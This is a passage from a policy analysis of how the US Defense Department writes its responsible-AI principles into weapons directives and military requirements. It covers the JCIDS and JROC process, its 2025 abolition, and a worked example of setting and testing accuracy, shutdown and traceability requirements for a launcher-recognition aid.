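The directive's central standard, that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, still has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, illustrates the problem with a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted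 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original judgment still covers each strike, or whether the commander would answer for an unlawful one. Requiring consistency with the "responsible" principle doesn't settle the matter, because that principle also relies on the word "appropriate".

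DoD may soon have to answer such questions. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Tan described the work as still under way, and it is unclear whether DoD met the deadline. The White House text calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention the 2020 principles. The new directive could therefore follow the president's order and still leave out the sentence that completed line 1.4.2.

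The Senate committee's draft bill would make parts of the policy harder to remove by writing the senior review into law. Liang reports that the bill would also require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind the weapon's choice of targets. Those provisions would give legal force to much of what DoD means by "governable" and "traceable". The House committee's version leaves more to DoD, and Liang judged in the summer of 2026 that it was unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

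## Writing the ethical principles into military requirements

DoD's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that forecasts aircraft repairs or translates documents. Officials have their best chance of applying the ethical principles to such systems early, when they write the requirements. The pathway's requirements-validation tenet covers that stage in four tasks (lines 4.1.1, 4.2.1, 4.2.2 and 4.2.3).

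In 2022 the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) was DoD's main process for setting requirements that mattered to more than one service. No public evidence shows that the tenet changed JCIDS before DoD abolished it.

### How a requirement became official

Under JCIDS, a sponsor, usually a military service or combatant command, began by documenting a capability gap, something that forces needed to do but could not. In the most important cases, the document went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), which was responsible for the process. Lower-ranking boards handled the rest. The council normally met once or twice a week under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the Army War College's *Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC)*, and its members were generals and admirals from the services and combatant commands.

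According to AcqNotes' *Joint Requirements Oversight Council*, the JROC could accept the risk of leaving the gap open or recommend new equipment, alone or with other changes. It could also approve changes to training, organization or policy without new equipment.

If the answer was new equipment, the sponsor wrote a second document with key performance parameters, the measurable attributes it considered critical. Each parameter has a minimum value (the threshold) and a desired value (the objective). For a truck, one parameter might be range, with a threshold of 400 kilometers and an objective of 500. Specialist offices certified the parts of the document in their own fields, such as intelligence support or weapon safety. The JROC then validated the parameters and approved the document. The sponsor needed the approved document for the next major decision on whether the program could proceed.

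Cost estimators then priced what was in the approved document, the program office turned it into contract specifications, and testers planned their trials around it. In slides on the pathway, the Software Engineering Institute (2022), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, presented RAI as the way DoD "must conduct" its AI work. But a strategy signed by the Deputy Secretary binds a contractor only if someone writes it into the contract.

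A log of which model version produced each result, for example, takes engineers time to build and costs the program money to store. If the requirement includes the log, the program manager has a budget for it and testers will check that it works. Otherwise, a manager who is short of money can drop it without asking anyone. Testers can still examine things the requirement leaves out, and some DoD policies apply regardless, but someone then has to find the time and money for the extra work.

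JCIDS never covered all of DoD's AI, however. Since 2020, DoD has had a separate acquisition route for software, and programs on it were largely exempt from the ordinary JCIDS process. Changing JCIDS alone would therefore have missed many of the programs most likely to use AI.

### The four tasks and what DoD delivered

Under line 4.1.1, the Joint Staff had to draft a JROC memorandum on changes to the way DoD sets requirements. The council records its decisions in such memoranda, so it could have used a signed one to make every sponsor address the principles when proposing an AI system. But the task required only a draft, so the Joint Staff could have finished it without a signature.

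The tenet named the JROC, but the pathway mentioned JCIDS only in its acronym list and glossary. The tenet therefore did not commit anyone to rewriting the JCIDS manual, the document sponsors followed. A revised manual would have been the best evidence that the tenet had made a difference.

No draft or signed Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC) memorandum on responsible AI (RAI) appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that the effort failed, because the Defense Department does not publish all JROC memoranda. The gap in the RAI Working Council's meetings may have delayed the work.

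Line 4.2.1 calls for a repository of reusable AI requirements. A program office writing its first AI requirement could start from wording that another office had already used and tested. The entries would need blanks for values that vary by system, because a two-second limit for shutting down a drone's targeting software would make little sense for a payroll tool.

A shared repository also needs shared terms, since two offices that mean different things by "reliable" cannot safely reuse each other's requirements. In *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the five principles were "not quite sufficient" for implementing RAI from development through to operations. CSET proposed that DoD largely adopt the terms in a draft risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)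 instead of inventing its own.

No such repository appears to be public. DoD could have an internal one, which would count as complete if program offices can search it and have used its entries in real requirements.

Line 4.2.2 would match the requirements in the repository to methods for testing them, so it depends on line 4.2.1. It would be sensible to do the two together, because if nobody can think of a test for a requirement, the wording is probably too vague. The CDAO has developed software for testing computer-vision models under the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program. This gives testers some of the methods they need, but no public catalog pairs each common requirement with a method.

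Line 4.2.3 calls for guidance for program offices, including those running smaller programs. These smaller programs stand to gain the most from written guidance because they are less likely to have come before the JROC or to employ an AI specialist.

The closest public product is the RAI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023. This voluntary online process draws on NIST's risk framework and on earlier guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that buys commercial technology. A project team uses it to record ethical and technical concerns, turn them into things it can assess, find suitable tools, log decisions and plan monitoring after deployment.

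The toolkit does much of what line 4.2.3 calls for, and its collection of tools helps with line 4.2.2. It is a poor substitute for line 4.2.1, because a team that has identified a concern still has to write its own requirement. It also cannot replace line 4.1.1, because the process is voluntary and a sponsor can ignore it. If a program office opens the toolkit after officials have approved its requirement, adding something new may mean reopening the budget and the contract.

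### A worked example

To illustrate the difficulty of writing ethical principles into requirements, suppose the Army wants an image-recognition aid that tells an analyst whether each vehicle in a drone image is a missile launcher.

The sponsor begins with the "reliable" principle and writes a key performance parameter that requires the aid to identify vehicles correctly 90% of the time (threshold) or 95% of the time (objective), in daylight, over desert and woodland.

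Testers now need enough trials to be reasonably sure that a worse system has not passed by luck. If the aid is right with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting n in a row right is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For 90% confidence, the testers choose n so that an aid performing only at level p would have no more than a 10% chance of a perfect score:

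n = ln(0.10) / ln(p)

The answer is 21.9 for p = 0.90 and 44.9 for p = 0.95, so the testers need 22 trials without an error to show that the system meets the threshold and 45 to show that it meets the objective.

The test is hard to pass even with so few trials. An aid with a true accuracy of 95% would complete 22 trials without an error only about a third of the time. Allowing one error would require 38 trials for the threshold and 77 for the objective.

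The trials must also be independent and representative of the conditions in the requirement. Forty-five frames from one video of the same truck are close to a single trial, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause it in the next. The result applies only to the version tested. If engineers later retrain the model, they may improve it overall but make it worse at something it used to do well.

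Even a perfectly run test can miss a serious fault. Suppose 80% of the test images show desert and 20% show woodland. An aid that is right 97.5% of the time in the desert and 60% of the time in woodland averages 90%, which meets the threshold, but a unit fighting in a forest would get a wrong answer four times in ten.

The parameter also treats all errors alike. Suppose the aid examines 10,000 vehicles, including 100 launchers, and correctly classifies 95% of the launchers and 95% of the other vehicles. It finds 95 launchers but also flags 495 other vehicles, so about five out of six alerts are wrong. A useless model that never flagged anything would score higher on the sponsor's measure, because it would classify 99% of the vehicles correctly.

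The sponsor can fix much of this by setting separate limits for missed launchers and false alarms in each type of terrain. But showing 95% on both measures in both terrains, with no errors allowed, takes 180 trials, in four sets of 45. Better requirements usually need more testing, which is one reason for testers to help write them.

For "governable", the sponsor requires the aid to stop within two seconds of the analyst's command (threshold) or one second (objective). Testers can easily check this with a stopwatch, but the test does not show whether the analyst would notice a problem in time to give the command, or whether the command would get through if part of the aid ran on a drone with a jammed radio link. The principle also requires systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences. To cover this, the sponsor might require the aid to warn the analyst when images look very different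 from its training data, and testers could measure how often it does so.

Part of the "traceable" principle converts fairly well into a requirement. The sponsor can require a record of the image, the model version and the result for every alert. The principle also calls for staff to understand the system well enough for their jobs, which is harder to express as a property of the software.

"Equitable" is even harder to turn into a requirement. It has no obvious application to an aid that only recognizes launchers, although it would matter if the aid made more mistakes about civilian vehicles common in one community than in another. For a model that ranks sailors for a training course, the sponsor could limit the difference between men and women, but would first have to decide which difference to measure. It could compare the share of each group that the model recommends, the share of people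 who would have passed that it overlooks, or the share of those it recommends who go on to fail. If the groups pass at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot equalize all three at once. The sponsor can use statistics to examine the trade-off, but someone still has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

The principle's wording adds to the problem because a reviewer would look for "deliberate steps" in the project's records, whereas a performance parameter measures how the finished system behaves. A team could take every reasonable step and still miss a numerical limit, or meet the limit without ever checking for bias.

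The "Responsible" principle mainly concerns people. To get some idea of whether the aid leaves analysts room to exercise judgment, the sponsor could plant errors in an exercise and measure how many they catch. But commanders use orders, training and the chain of command to settle who answers for a mistaken strike; no feature of the software determines it. JCIDS could address these matters because the JROC could approve changes to training and policy alongside equipment. A memorandum under line 4.1.1 could have told sponsors of AI systems to propose such changes together with the equipment.

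### The end of JCIDS

In August 2025 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered DoD to abolish JCIDS. The new framework gives the services more authority and ties requirements more closely to funding, according to *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, Inside Defense, 2026).

Under its new charter, which took effect on 15 January 2026, the JROC no longer validates the services' requirements. It now concentrates on "joint operational problems", according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a briefing hosted by the Military Health System Research Symposium, a DoD medical conference.

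A manual dated 5 August 2026 lists six performance attributes for the services to consider, none of which is about AI ethics. A service can still add its own requirements, such as a limit on false alarms or a time for switching a system off. The mandatory parameters under JCIDS, which included survivability and sustainment, did not cover AI ethics either. The reform removed a place where DoD could have added a joint check on AI, but there is no public sign that such a check ever existed.

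Earlier JROC memoranda remain in force. That includes the one under line 4.1.1, if the council signed one, although any instructions in it for filling in JCIDS documents would now have nothing to apply to. The JROC also recorded its approvals in memoranda, so the parameters it validated for older systems before 2026 presumably still bind those programs.

### Speed and the case for a joint check

Critics of JCIDS objected largely to its delays. A requirement took about 300 days on average to get through the process and needed six to eight certifications. That is especially long for an AI program, whose developers may replace the underlying model before officials have approved the document describing it. MHSRS calls the old system "document-heavy compliance" with "consensus-based validation". A further certification for RAI would have lengthened the process, and sponsors might well have treated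 it as another form to complete.

A detailed requirement can also be wrong. The sponsor in the invented example did not know at first that false alarms would be the main problem. A team that tested an early version with real analysts would probably find this out within weeks, and would then want to change the requirement without waiting most of a year for permission.

The argument for a joint check is that it supports two of the tenet's own aims, traceability and outside oversight. Traceability means that someone can trace a military need to the requirement and then to the test result. Outside oversight matters most when a program is in trouble. A service that writes, approves and pays for its own requirement can lower the threshold from 90% to 80% without persuading anyone outside the service. Services may also set different limits for very similar tools, leaving a joint commander with two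 launcher detectors that make different kinds of mistakes.

The JROC gave only limited protection, though. Many of its members were senior officers of the services whose proposals they were judging, and GAO reported in 2008 that the process had validated virtually every proposal that sponsors submitted. The council's generals were also poorly placed to notice that a system averaging 90% overall was failing in woodland. Certifying offices with the right specialists might have noticed, but JCIDS had no certification devoted to AI ethics.

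Shared knowledge is probably the stronger argument for joint work. The repository and the matching test methods in lines 4.2.1 and 4.2.2 would let one service learn from another's mistakes without giving anybody a veto or adding months to a program. Neither depends on JCIDS, so DoD could still deliver both. Line 4.1.1 fits the new arrangement much less well because a JROC memorandum no longer reaches the officials who approve most requirements.

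Those officials now sit on the services' boards, such as the Army Requirements Oversight Council. A board could decline to approve an AI requirement until the sponsor had set separate limits for different errors, stated how operators would switch the system off, and agreed on the tests with the people who would run them. Each service's RAI Lead is the obvious person to propose such a rule. The JROC could also help slightly by including conditions such as reliable identification when it describes a joint problem for the services to solve. If requirements and funding are now more closely linked, as Bertuca reports, a principle's chance of being funded depends more than it did under JCIDS on whether a service board includes it in the requirement.
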